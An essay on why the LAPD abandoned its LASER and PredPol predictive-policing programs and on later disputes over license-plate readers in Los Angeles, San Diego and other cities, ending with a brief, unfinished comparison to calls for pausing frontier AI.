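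By the department's count, police cars spent 138,498 hours in LASER Zones in 2018. Just over half of those hours came from empty parked cars. Three areas had drawn a zone around a police building, so the system counted cars parked at the station as a deterrent to crime. These cars may have accounted for up to a third of all the recorded time. Excluding parked cars, each zone got about 4.6 hours a day. Officers spent nearly 40% of that time at the scene of an incident, generally because a dispatcher had sent them there.

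Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and by 4% elsewhere in the same police areas. Crime was not reliably lower when officers spent more time in the zones. In the first quarter of 2018, officers spent 23% more time there than a year earlier, and violent crime fell by 2%. In the last quarter, they spent 17% less time there, and violent crime fell by 9%. The auditors could compare the two years in 13 areas. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of them and the same or worse in six, about what chance would produce.

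LASER's designers had reported much better results from the pilot. Homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and violent crime fell significantly there but not in 18 other areas. These results are some evidence in the program's favor, but they cover one area in one period, the evaluators had helped design the program, and the auditors knew of no later study of the areas that copied it.

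PredPol's records were also hard to interpret. The department measured patrol time in the red boxes with two systems, which produced very different totals. For the Harbor area in 2018, one recorded 9 hours and the other 373. The auditors gave up on comparing patrol time with crime in each area. They did count visits to the boxes for January 2019, and the most visited box, with 458 of the 24,247 visits, contained a police building.

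PredPol probably didn't prevent much crime, since 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute. The coalition claimed in its petition that the software was "saturating" neighborhoods with police. The short visits are evidence against that too, though officers returned to a few boxes more than a hundred times in the month.

The auditors did not recommend ending any program. If the department kept a list of offenders, they wanted it to state why each person was listed, limit how often officers could contact them, and drop the minimum number of names. They wanted the zones redrawn to leave out police buildings. They also suggested that the department consult residents and commissioners before starting anything similar.

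### How the department gave up LASER

When the report came out, the LAPD was planning to fix its list. Under the proposed rules, analysts would choose only people with a history of serious violent crime and would no longer count gang membership or police contacts. People on the list could find out they were on it and appeal. These changes would have ended the loop in which being stopped raised a person's score, and each area would no longer have had to find 12 names.

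The department never used the revised list. On April 5 Chief Michel Moore wrote to the commissioners that officers would stop using the bulletins and go back to tracking people on parole or recently out of jail. Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* described him as "bowing to criticism" from the auditors and privacy groups.

Moore still wanted to rework the location programs and keep them running. At the commission's meeting on April 9, commissioner Dale Bonner asked, "Why not push the pause button?", in effect proposing a moratorium until somebody had evaluated the programs. Moore answered that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. Bonner compared reworking the programs while they ran to repairing a car while driving it down the highway. The commissioners told the department to report back on PredPol but did not order a pause.

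The next day, Moore and other leaders ended all of LASER, including the zones. Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) quotes department spokesman Josh Rubenstein as saying of the data, "It was inconsistent," and adding, "We're pulling back." Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith gave a different reason, saying the decision recognized that the programs had "eroded public trust".

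### PredPol's last year

PredPol stayed in use for another year. In October 2019 the department announced changes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data*. A new unit would oversee data programs, the public would get regular reports, and officers would stop logging the time they spent in the boxes. The department was finishing a manual and expected to measure results in early 2020.

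Hamid Khan of the coalition told the audience there was "no kinder, gentler predictive policing system". He had sent the commissioners a letter against PredPol signed by more than 400 academics. In April, graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had asked the commission to disregard research by PredPol's cofounder Jeff Brantingham, a professor there, because he was evaluating his own product. After a police officer declared the meeting an unlawful assembly and the crowd left, the commissioners voted 3–0 to accept the changes.

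Six months later, in a memo dated April 15, 2020, and quoted by BuzzFeed News, Moore wrote that the mayor had frozen new contracts because of the city's finances and the pandemic, and that the department would "immediately discontinue the use of PredPol". On April 21 he told the commissioners it was "a hard decision" and mentioned projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD will end controversial program that aimed to predict crime* (2020). At the same meeting, Khan credited "the hard work of community folks".

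### Whether the campaign or the audit ended LASER

The department suspended LASER's list about seven months before the auditors reported, so the audit cannot have caused the suspension. The suspension followed the July 2018 hearing, where the coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union had publicly criticized the programs. Commanders may also have expected the coming review to go badly. Moore connected the final decision on the bulletins to the criticism. According to ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations* (2019), he spoke of "concerns relative to whether or not it truly was fair or unbiased" and said he had acted on the bulletins the previous August.

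The timing also suggests that public pressure helped end the zones. Moore was still defending the location programs on April 9, four weeks after the audit came out, and said that data-driven strategies had helped bring crime to its lowest level in years. He ended the zones the next day, just after his civilian overseers had questioned him about the auditors' findings in front of a hostile crowd.

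The audit still gave those commissioners much of what they needed. Critics had been calling LASER racist for years, and the department had answered that its methods were objective. That claim was harder to defend for a list on which one person in six had no score. The commission ordered the audit at the coalition's request, so without the coalition there might have been no audit. It therefore makes little sense to treat the campaign and the audit as rival explanations of LASER's end.

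Money may have mattered a little, because by September 2018 the department had spent almost all of LASER's federal grants. But Rubenstein blamed the data, and analysts and officers did most of the work as part of their ordinary jobs, which the city would pay for anyway.

PredPol also faced pressure and had bad data, so those problems do not explain why it survived. It probably survived because it was easier to defend. Moore and his assistant chief repeatedly pointed out in October that it had no list of names. LASER's designers based their claims on one area, while PredPol had a randomized trial behind it, though the trial was weaker than its headline suggested. LASER also carried more legal risk, since its instructions had encouraged officers to stop people without making clear that they needed a lawful reason.

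### Whether the pandemic ended PredPol

Moore's explanation for ending PredPol seems to conflict with the March 2019 audit, which recorded that the department was getting the software free, but both could be true. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reported that the department was letting a nine-year agreement expire. If PredPol's makers wanted payment for a new agreement, keeping the software could have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a freeze on new contracts would have stopped the renewal.

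So the budget explanation is plausible, and it accounts for the date better than anything else. The department had been working on PredPol's new manual only months earlier, which suggests it was not yet planning to drop the program. The decision cannot have been a response to the protests over George Floyd's murder, because they began later that spring. Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020), an opinion piece, concludes that neither activists nor oversight ended the program.

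The budget alone doesn't explain why the department dropped PredPol, because a tight budget only forces a department to choose what to give up. Moore said he would spend the money on "more central activities", which doesn't explain why PredPol had become less central. After nine years the department could not show that it reduced crime, and the coalition had made it embarrassing to keep. A chief with evidence that the software prevented thousands of car thefts, and no protesters at his meetings, would have had a much better case for an exception to the freeze.

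But the campaign may have mattered less than Khan claimed. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2019 that numerous police departments had given up PredPol because it did not help reduce crime and gave officers information they already had. Los Angeles might eventually have dropped it for the same reasons without a campaign. To separate the causes, a researcher would want the price PredPol's makers asked for a renewal and the department's internal messages from before the pandemic. If commanders were already planning in January 2020 to let the agreement lapse, the budget was an excuse, but if they had set money aside to renew it, Moore was probably telling the truth.

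### The department's interest in newer methods

Moore never said predictive policing was wrong. He told the commissioners in April 2019 that the department would look for "new or emerging ideas that hold promise", and the auditors had already recorded the department's plan to adopt an approach called "precision policing". When he ended PredPol, he said its underlying principles were valid and that crime analysts had other systems to find where crime was occurring. The department had published its handbook on data-informed community policing the day before he ended the program.

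The department's newer methods help explain why it could give up both programs without losing much. They explain the timing less convincingly. In March 2019 the department was still rewriting the rules for its list, and in October it was still improving PredPol. If it had simply moved on to something better, it would have had little reason to spend months repairing tools it was about to discard. The newer methods probably made the decisions easier after pressure, poor evidence and the budget had made the old programs hard to keep.

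### An audit that abolitionists asked for

The coalition had asked for this audit even though it rejected oversight as a goal and audits are reformist by Critical Resistance's tests. In its petition, the coalition gave the audit a narrower purpose, "to expose the human rights violations of our communities".

The auditors treated the problems mostly as failures of management, and their remedies would have kept the same programs but managed them better. Garcia was disappointed that the report ignored the harm to people police had targeted. The coalition told the LAPD to "stop legitimizing harmful predictive policing programs by attempting to 'reform' them".

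Some of the findings were helpful to the police. The petition accused the LAPD of using the zones to evict people, but the auditors generally found no evictions in the database and described most dealings with business owners as cooperative. Their racial comparison did not suggest that the list was more racially skewed than arrests were. The department could have cited these findings, improved its paperwork, and kept the program.

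The coalition already had a campaign that could use the rest of the audit's findings. It could take the zero-point listings and the parked cars to a public meeting, where commissioners had to answer for them, and demand an end to programs that the auditors only wanted to improve. The coalition rejected the audit's recommendations but used its findings to get the result it wanted. This supports Ahmed's view that transparency can serve abolitionist ends when organizers are ready to act on what they learn. But PredPol faced the same audit, the same campaign and many of the same meetings, and for a year the result was a manual and a new oversight unit.

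### Other algorithms that organizations gave up

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 campaigns against algorithms used in policing, welfare, hiring, health care and other fields. They built a timeline for each from news reports, court papers and similar public sources. In 24 cases the owner had abandoned the algorithm in at least one place. The researchers divided the usual course of events into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

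- **Discovery:** the public learns that the algorithm exists or does harm.
- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence about it.
- **Dissemination:** they spread their concerns more widely.
- **Dialogue:** the owner responds to them.
- **Decision:** the owner, a court or a government decides whether to repair or abandon it.
- **Death:** the owner stops using it and deals, or fails to deal, with its effects.

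Los Angeles fits this sequence well. The coalition learned about LASER through a records request, much as students in Pittsburgh learned about that city's predictive policing pilot. It then published its evidence and confronted the department at public hearings. In-person protests were uncommon among the 40 cases, and all of them concerned systems meant for a particular locality, as LASER was. Johnson and colleagues also found that many owners tried to fix their systems before abandoning them, as the LAPD did with both programs.

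The coalition sued only for documents and left the decision to end the programs to the police and their commissioners. In the lawsuits covered by the study, courts in Arkansas, Idaho and the Netherlands ended algorithms by finding them unlawful, which took years. Most of the abandoned algorithms in the study, however, similarly ended by their owners' choice.

The reasons Los Angeles gave fit the study's findings less well. Few owners in the study publicly explained why they stopped using their algorithms, and those who did often mentioned the harm the algorithms had done. The LAPD's official reasons were inconsistent data and a shortage of money, although Moore mentioned fairness when he gave up the bulletins. Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as a decision to stop using an algorithm because of its harms or potential harms, so the end of PredPol in Los Angeles would not qualify if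 Moore dropped it only to save money. The researchers acknowledge that public sources may not reveal an organization's real motives, and that money may have played a part in other cases too.

The study also cannot show how often such campaigns succeed. Its 40 cases all attracted critics and left enough public documents to reconstruct what happened, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. An agency that quietly stopped using software because it didn't work would probably not appear in the sample. Several of the police departments that dropped PredPol may have done this, and comparing them with Los Angeles would be the natural way to measure what the campaign there added.

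Few owners in the study went back to correct past decisions or compensate the people affected. When LASER ended, the coalition was still trying to learn how the program had affected people. "We need to know the impact," Khan said. A trial over the records was due that August. According to CBS News, the coalition was still waiting long afterwards for the policy that explained how police had created the zones.

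## What replaced the programs that were dropped

In April 2020, the same month it gave up PredPol, the LAPD announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. If the new program did much the same work as the old ones, this was substitution, and the campaign had won less than it seemed. If officers lost a way of picking out people or places and did not get it back, police surveillance did shrink.

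### Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing

The LAPD presented the program as a more open way to use data. The department promised to measure results and efficiency, and spoke of transparency and of checking its work for "fairness, accuracy, and effectiveness". The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which quotes this language, thought the department had attached its old data-mining to two popular reform ideas, community policing and police accountability. "Who asked police to use data-mining for accountability and fairness?" the group wrote. A reporter who produced a series on LASER and PredPol similarly called the new program a "second generation" of the old ones in the Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting on the long shadow of the LAPD’s data-driven policing programs*.

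By then the department had stopped using LASER's point scores, bulletins and fixed zones, and PredPol's red boxes. It still studied crime data to decide where to send police, a practice Chief Moore had defended as valid on the day he told the commissioners about PredPol.

Ending LASER probably changed more than ending PredPol. A man on LASER's list no longer had his photograph and address on a sheet at roll call, and a stop no longer added a point to his score. That was a real reduction in surveillance, though a smaller one if he was on parole, because officers had gone back to tracking parolees. For a block inside one of PredPol's boxes, the change was probably slight, because the department still had the crime analysts whose maps had worked about as well as PredPol's in the field trial.

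Neither the coalition nor the reporter gives figures on where officers spent their time after April 2020. The department's location devices could provide them. If patrol cars were still on the same streets for the same hours, "repackaged" would fairly describe the place-based half of the work.

### PredPol after Los Angeles

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, dropping the reference to predictive policing. The company closed at the end of 2023. By then the maker of ShotSpotter, renamed SoundThinking that year, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was taking over its patents and some of its customers. SoundThinking already sold a rival product for directing patrols, ResourceRouter, which grew out of HunchLab, a forecasting tool it bought in 2018.

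PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, no longer exists, but SoundThinking, a larger company, has its staff and sells software for the same purpose. The coalition could not have prevented this by winning in Los Angeles, since a cancelled contract binds only the city that cancels it. PredPol's end is also poor evidence that its method survived, because SoundThinking had its own forecasting software and may have wanted the engineers and customers more than the method.

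### Flock Safety's cameras

The largest recent fight over police technology in Los Angeles has been about automated license plate readers. These cameras photograph every passing car, read its plate and check the number against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. They do not predict crime, so they are not a replacement for PredPol. The LAPD had them long before it dropped LASER or PredPol, and LASER's analysts searched plate records on Palantir's platform. The department would very likely have bought more even if it had kept both programs. But the fight shows what can happen when a city drops a supplier and still wants the product.

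That supplier was Flock Safety, an Atlanta company with cameras in about 6,000 communities. According to the coalition, the LAPD had an agreement with Flock as early as 2019. Under a new agreement in July 2023, Flock gave the department its data for free.

Private donors often paid for the cameras. In 2025 the police commission and the City Council accepted $200,000 worth of Flock cameras from a neighborhood association in Cheviot Hills, a wealthy area. In January 2026 the council voted 10 to 4 to accept plate readers for the Wilshire area from the Los Angeles Police Foundation (Los Angeles City Clerk, *Official Action of the Los Angeles City Council*, 2026). When a tool is free, nobody has to argue for it over other spending, an advantage PredPol had also once had.

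The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition demanded that the city cancel every partnership with Flock Safety "with immediate effect" in *Communities Demand End to LAPD Partnership with Flock Safety* (2026), a notice for a March 3 press conference. Its main complaint was that license plate data helped federal agents find immigrants to deport. The notice cites a report by the news site CalMatters that the LAPD had searched plate records on behalf of federal immigration agencies as recently as May 2025.

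Commissioner Jeff Skobin asked why the LAPD was "so confident" that federal agents could not get at its data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body*. Flock had recently admitted that out-of-state agencies had gained access to license plate data from nearby Ventura County, and Chief Jim McDonnell said he had ordered an internal audit to look for similar leaks at the LAPD. In a May 29 motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2026), councilmember Ysabel Jurado asked the commission not to sign any new agreements with Flock and asked the police to draw up a plan for removing its cameras.

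### The agreement lapses

The LAPD let the agreement expire that summer. Most accounts, including MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026), give the date as July 11, 2026, while Fortune (2026) gives June. Jurado's motion implies a later date, because it lists July 23, 2023 as the start of the three-year agreement. July 11 is the most likely, since the coalition's notice gives July 11, 2023 as the signing date.

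The LAPD wanted clearer terms on who owned the data, who could see it and what would happen after a breach, and it said it would negotiate a new agreement with Flock. McDonnell did not say that plate readers were wrong or useless. According to Biometric Update's *LAPD’s withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*, Flock called the lapse a pause and hoped to restore the partnership. Councilmember Hugo Soto-Martínez's office told residents in Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026) that many had welcomed the end of the contract but learned four days later that the police were working on another.

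The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General had just finished its own study, *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026), which covered August and September 2025. In those two months, alerts led police to 337 stolen vehicles, and other alerts led to 68 stops and 74 arrests. Soto-Martínez's office drew attention to the report's count of at least 161 alerts for cars that were not stolen, or about one for every two recoveries. A false alert is serious for the driver because officers who act on it may approach the car expecting a dangerous thief.

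The inspector general recommended that the department install no new readers and sign no new contracts for them until the city had heard from the public and reassessed its vendors and their data-sharing. He also wanted every future agreement to require the commission's approval "regardless of cost", so that free cameras would no longer be exempt. On July 14 the commissioners approved his findings and recommendations.

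This moratorium lasted ten weeks. The inspector general's office held a session on Zoom on July 30 and took written comments for another week, according to its notice, *Public Listening Session* (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, 2026). On September 22 the commissioners approved a trial of new plate readers from Axon Enterprise, which already sold the LAPD its Tasers and body cameras. The commissioners both set the conditions for ending the moratorium and decided when the department had met them.

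### The City Council and Axon

The commissioners approved two deals with Axon in September, and press reports later mixed them up. One was a ten-year, $235 million contract. Under it, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026), Axon would supply more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras that can read license plates, thousands of body cameras, new Tasers, and Draft One, software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The other was a free three-month pilot that would put plate readers on streetlights.

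On October 6 the City Council voted 10 to 4 to take up the commission's decision. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s $235-million deal with license plate reader company put on hold* reported that this overruled the $235 million contract, which is probably a mistake. The motion concerned a decision that "does not require Council approval", which is how city officials described the pilot. The newspaper's later articles say that the vote was about the pilot and that Axon had "recently secured" the $235 million contract. The vote also didn't reject anything. Soto-Martínez and council president Marqueece Harris-Dawson, who proposed it, wrote that the purpose was "not necessarily to veto" but to let the public and councilmembers examine the department's new safeguards.

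Two weeks later the Public Safety Committee voted 3 to 2 to recommend a veto. According to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026), the pilot would have 30 cameras, far fewer than the "hundreds" in some other reports. Commander Randy Goddard told the committee that the cameras did not recognize faces or identify drivers. He also said that an alert alone would not justify a stop, because an officer would first have to confirm it from another source. LASER's bulletins were supposed to carry a similar warning, but many areas had not used the approved format.

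On October 27 the full council voted 9 to 6 for the veto, one vote short of the ten that opponents needed to send the agreement back to the commission (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Soto-Martínez had wanted an outside audit of how police had used plate data, commission oversight of data-sharing, and tighter limits on who in the department could search the data. MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026) lists Harris-Dawson among the six who voted against the veto.

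The campaign seems to have changed some minds on the council. In January the council voted 10 to 4 to accept the donated readers for Wilshire, but in October nine members voted for the veto, including five who had accepted the Wilshire readers. The change cannot all be credited to the coalition, because the two proposals were different and federal immigration raids had made plate data a more sensitive subject by October. The nine votes were a majority but not enough for a veto, so the readers went ahead.

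### Ordinary cameras on Western Avenue

The pilot's opponents did stop one set of Axon readers. The LAPD had planned to install 18 cameras with plate recognition and live video along Western Avenue, where it was targeting sex trafficking, and Axon had offered to donate them. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* (2026) reported in November that Soto-Martínez's district had turned down the donation. "We are against ALPRs [automated license plate readers]," his spokesperson said.

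The district is now considering ordinary cameras for the same street, which the Bureau of Street Lighting would maintain. Jayme Kusyk, a Koreatown resident and coalition member, welcomed the refusal but criticized the replacement. "A camera is a camera is a camera," she said, arguing that filming the street would still lead police to treat sex workers as criminals.

An ordinary camera collects less. Police cannot search its footage for every appearance of one car across the city, at least not without other software, and that feature was what worried people concerned about immigration enforcement. The difference may hardly matter to a sex worker on Western Avenue, because the danger to her comes from an officer who can see the street. The replacement can therefore be a real improvement for drivers but do almost nothing for the people police were targeting.

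### Whether the coalition predicted this

In July, Grace Zhang of the coalition told CALÓ News that the LAPD would "never actually wanna end their contract with Flock Safety". In the reporter's paraphrase, she expected the department to "reform and sanitize" the contract so that surveillance could continue.

By November, Zhang's prediction was only partly right. The LAPD had responded to the scandal with a better-written contract, as she expected, but it had obtained the stricter terms from Axon and had no new agreement with Flock. Police officials said they had lost access to Flock's cameras, and both candidates for mayor wanted the break to be permanent. The department said it was still open to working with Flock if the company accepted stricter terms.

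Under the new terms, the LAPD will own the data and may use it only for criminal investigations, missing persons and other "serious public safety matters". Department policy bars searches based solely on protest or other protected activity. The Peruvian newspaper El Comercio reported in *Confirmado, LAPD instalará 30 cámaras que leen las matrículas de los autos* that the department would also limit access to 4,000 officers and cut the period open to routine searches from two years to 90 days.

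Four thousand is still almost half of an 8,500-officer force. The 90-day limit is a bigger change, but its effect depends on the number of license plate readers. If readers record a driver twice a day, they produce 1,460 readings of her in two years but only 180 in 90 days. If the city later had eight times as many readers on her route, they would record her 16 times a day, and officers could search 1,440 readings from 90 days alone. Thirty streetlight cameras will not produce that large an increase. The 1,600 patrol-car cameras could add much more, although some may replace readers that police cars already have.

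Hamid Khan of the coalition objected that exchanging one company for another leaves the larger system in place. "It's not about just one license plate reader," he told the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper's *Amid Flock backlash, LAPD moves forward with license plate readers* supports him on one point, reporting that the LAPD also uses Axon's Fusus. That system combines 911 audio with video from body-worn, dashboard and surveillance cameras, so police can watch much of the city from one room. A department that buys its cameras, storage and report-writing software from Axon will find it harder to drop any one of them later.

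Many of Flock's cameras are also still running in Los Angeles. Homeowners' associations and other private groups own many of them, and the LAPD's lapsed agreement governed only the department's access to them. In October, the coalition sued councilmember Traci Park for records about dozens of the cameras in her district, citing documents that showed her office had set aside more than $450,000 for over 100 plate scanners.

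### Other cities that left Flock

Substitution is not inevitable, since many cities that left Flock have not signed with a new supplier. The Los Angeles Times, using the volunteer database DeFlock, counted about 100 cities that had switched off their Flock cameras, cancelled contracts or refused new ones. Several of them, the largest being Denver, had signed with Axon or another plate reader company. The count does not give a rate of substitution, because some of the other cities may sign with a new company once their councils stop watching, and others may already have readers from a second vendor.

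Reno, Nevada, changed suppliers quickest. In October 2026 the city announced that it was ending its Flock contract, and later that month the council approved a deal with Axon, six days after making the details public. KUNR's *‘We got this incredibly wrong’* (2026) reports that the deal includes drones and up to 50 fixed plate readers, on top of more than 100 already in patrol cars. Flock's cameras took still images, while Axon's can also stream live video. The council won some stronger privacy rules, including deletion of plate data after 15 days. The new cameras and rules will be in place from January 2027.

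After Tempe, Arizona, cancelled Flock, its council bought new patrol-car cameras from Axon as part of a contract worth nearly $7 million. The contract describes the cameras as "not ALPR enabled", but according to ABC15's *Tempe approves multi-million dollar deal to consolidate police technology agreements*, the city could add plate reading later with a subscription. Tempe says it has no plans to. Bobby Nichols, the only councilmember who voted against the deal, has proposed a ban on all police use of plate readers, which would apply regardless of what the cameras can do.

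Santa Ana, south of Los Angeles, went further than either when its council voted 6 to 0 in November to end the city's contracts with Flock and with Motorola, its other supplier of plate readers. The Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* mentions no replacement. Because the council cancelled both contracts, the police could not shift their searches to the other company's cameras. Jessie Lopez, a departing councilmember, also wanted the cameras taken down as soon as possible, which would make it harder for a later council to restart the network.

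The reasons officials give for leaving a supplier may help predict what comes next. The LAPD complained about Flock's terms, so a company with better terms could replace it. A council that objects to recording everyone's movements has less reason to hire another vendor. This pattern comes from only a few cities, and Santa Ana's vote is too recent to show whether its police will stay without license plate readers.

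### Bans in Santa Cruz, Oakland and the European Union

A ban on a type of technology is meant to prevent a switch of supplier like Reno's. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police had been early users of PredPol but had stopped before the vote, so the ban mainly kept them from resuming. The council can still allow a tool if it finds, based on peer-reviewed evidence, that the tool will protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias. Oakland, whose police had considered PredPol and decided against it, added a ban to its surveillance ordinance a few months later.

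Neither ban covered license plate readers. Santa Cruz later installed Flock cameras, and the coalition's March notice lists it among the cities that have since cancelled them. In 2024 California's governor announced that the state would place about 480 Flock cameras in Oakland and on nearby highways. The bans can fairly be credited with keeping out crime forecasting, but they did not reduce surveillance in general, and a rule about forecasts shouldn't be expected to limit cameras. Abolishing police surveillance would require winning a separate fight over each new kind of tool or passing a law that covered them all.

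The European Union's AI Act contains the widest ban, but its scope is narrow. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they rely solely on profiling the person or judging personality traits. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict behavior. The ban does not apply to systems that help a human decide whether someone was involved in a crime, if that decision already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It also generally does not cover forecasts about places.

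Most of the programs in the American dispute would probably have been legal under these rules. PredPol made forecasts only about places. LASER scored people, but analysts added up the points by hand, so it might not have counted as an AI system. Chicago's Strategic Subject List comes closest to what the Act forbids, since a statistical model calculated its scores. Even so, the police department could have argued that the list did not rest "solely" on profiling, because its staff had changed some of the names.

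The word "solely" also gives police a legal way to replace a banned tool. If a developer adds other evidence to a risk score, the system moves from the Act's list of prohibited practices to its list of high-risk uses, where the law requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The European ban therefore abolishes the crudest individual scores and regulates most of the others. It is hard to tell so soon after the ban took effect whether police forces have made this switch.

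### Disclosure without a vote in New York

New York City's disclosure law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and take public comments. An inspector general then checks whether the police follow the policies. The Act does not give the City Council a vote on whether police may have a tool. Khan and White cite the Act in arguing against oversight ordinances.

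The police could meet many of these duties with broadly written policies. The inspector general found in 2022 that the department had grouped several technologies under single policies, which made it easier to bring in a new device without a separate disclosure. The police gave up a robot dog in 2021 after public protest, then brought it back in 2023, with the law in force throughout. Its return suggests that disclosure alone does not prevent a dropped tool from coming back. It does not show that the law made surveillance grow, because the department had been buying such equipment for years before the law.

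The stronger type of surveillance oversight ordinance adds a vote by elected officials, as in Oakland and San Diego. The coalition's best evidence against this type was Brian Hofer's assurance to the LAPD that his model had never "permanently rejected" a proposal.

### San Diego's annual review

In November 2026 the San Diego City Council voted unanimously to withdraw the police department's authorization to use Flock's plate readers, as part of the yearly review that the city's surveillance ordinance requires. It also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw authorization for Smart Streetlights, the camera network that the readers are attached to. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* calls the council's decision a "stunning turnaround", because a majority had voted five months earlier to continue the Flock contract.

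In between, a scandal broke when news came out that San Diego police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department insisted that this was not misuse and told the council that it audited every search weekly. Both statements can be true, which shows a weakness in the safeguards that Los Angeles has just adopted. An audit catches only what the rules forbid, and the San Diego police believed that their rules allowed them to track a woman who was not suspected of any crime.

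The vote clearly refutes the claim that these laws never lead a council to reject anything. Although reviews usually end in approval, they gave the council a regular occasion to refuse a tool, and when the scandal broke, council president Joe LaCava could move the review up from December. The claim that these laws never lead a council to reject anything "permanently" is harder to refute. Raul Campillo, a former supporter, withdrew his vote "until" the police could demonstrate safeguards, and Marni von Wilpert, who was absent, had called for a pause and stronger oversight. Some who opposed Flock in November could vote for a plate reader next year.

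The cameras are still on their poles and will stay there until the city and Flock agree on how to remove them. Removal is complicated because the cameras are tied to a 2024 streetlight contract with Ubicquia, which is also due to install Axon's readers in Los Angeles. Police may no longer use the system, but a future council could restore it by vote, without new equipment. On the same night, the council renewed dozens of other surveillance technologies.

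The review usually protects most of what police have, and abolitionists can cite those renewals as proof. But Los Angeles did worse that autumn by the coalition's own standard, even though abolitionists had run one of the country's most determined campaigns there and a majority of the council came to agree with them about the pilot. This was partly because San Diego's reformist law let opponents of surveillance win with a smaller share of the council. Five of San Diego's nine council members were enough to end authorization for the streetlights, while nine of 15 in Los Angeles, a slightly larger share, failed to stop Axon.

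San Diego police may still look for a replacement, which could be more officers rather than another camera. After the vote, the head of the officers' union said the city should concentrate on hiring, since the department was filling fewer than half of the places in its academy. In Los Angeles, by contrast, Park had argued that the LAPD needed plate readers because it could not recruit enough officers. If both are right that cameras and officers can replace each other, a city that gives up one may add more of the other. Replacing cameras with officers could be acceptable to a resident who objects only to mass tracking, but not to someone who wants to abolish policing.

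## Whether stopping and aligning frontier AI repeat the same split

Most people who want to stop frontier AI would let it resume if someone could show that it was safe, so they want a moratorium, with alignment as a condition for ending it. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition wanted to abolish PredPol and never named a standard that would make it acceptable to use again.

### What the calls to stop would stop

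The strictest well-known call to stop frontier AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task) would kill everyone if built with anything like today's methods. Developers train such systems instead of writing out the systems' goals, so they cannot be sure what those goals end up being. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt and to monitor large collections of advanced chips to prevent cheating.

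*The Problem*, an essay on the same danger, explains why there might be little warning. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, so AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

The phrase "anything like today's methods" leaves a way for the halt to end. A researcher who learned how to control a superintelligence would have answered the book's main argument, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this soon, so their moratorium could last for decades. The Los Angeles coalition's opposition to listing "chronic offenders" does not depend on whether someone finds a safe way to do it.

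A much shorter statement from October 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence and sets two explicit conditions for lifting it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, scientists must broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

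Supporters disagree about what to call the proposed halt. The newsletter calls it a "moratorium", while a signatory writing in Asia Times describes it as a global ban and says it is not a temporary pause. A halt with stated conditions for ending is a moratorium, however long it lasts. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that the conditions had been met, which is a harder question than what to call the halt. The Los Angeles police commissioners decided for themselves when to end their 2026 halt on new plate readers, which lasted ten weeks.

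The statement is also narrow. The Future of Life Institute says other AI tools could help solve pressing problems, so a signatory can oppose superintelligence and still want better AI for medicine, much as someone can oppose PredPol and still want police.

### Proposals to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

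People with very different views could therefore sign the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected signers' reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who signed as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping." The 2020 facial recognition bill could attract a similar mix of supporters.

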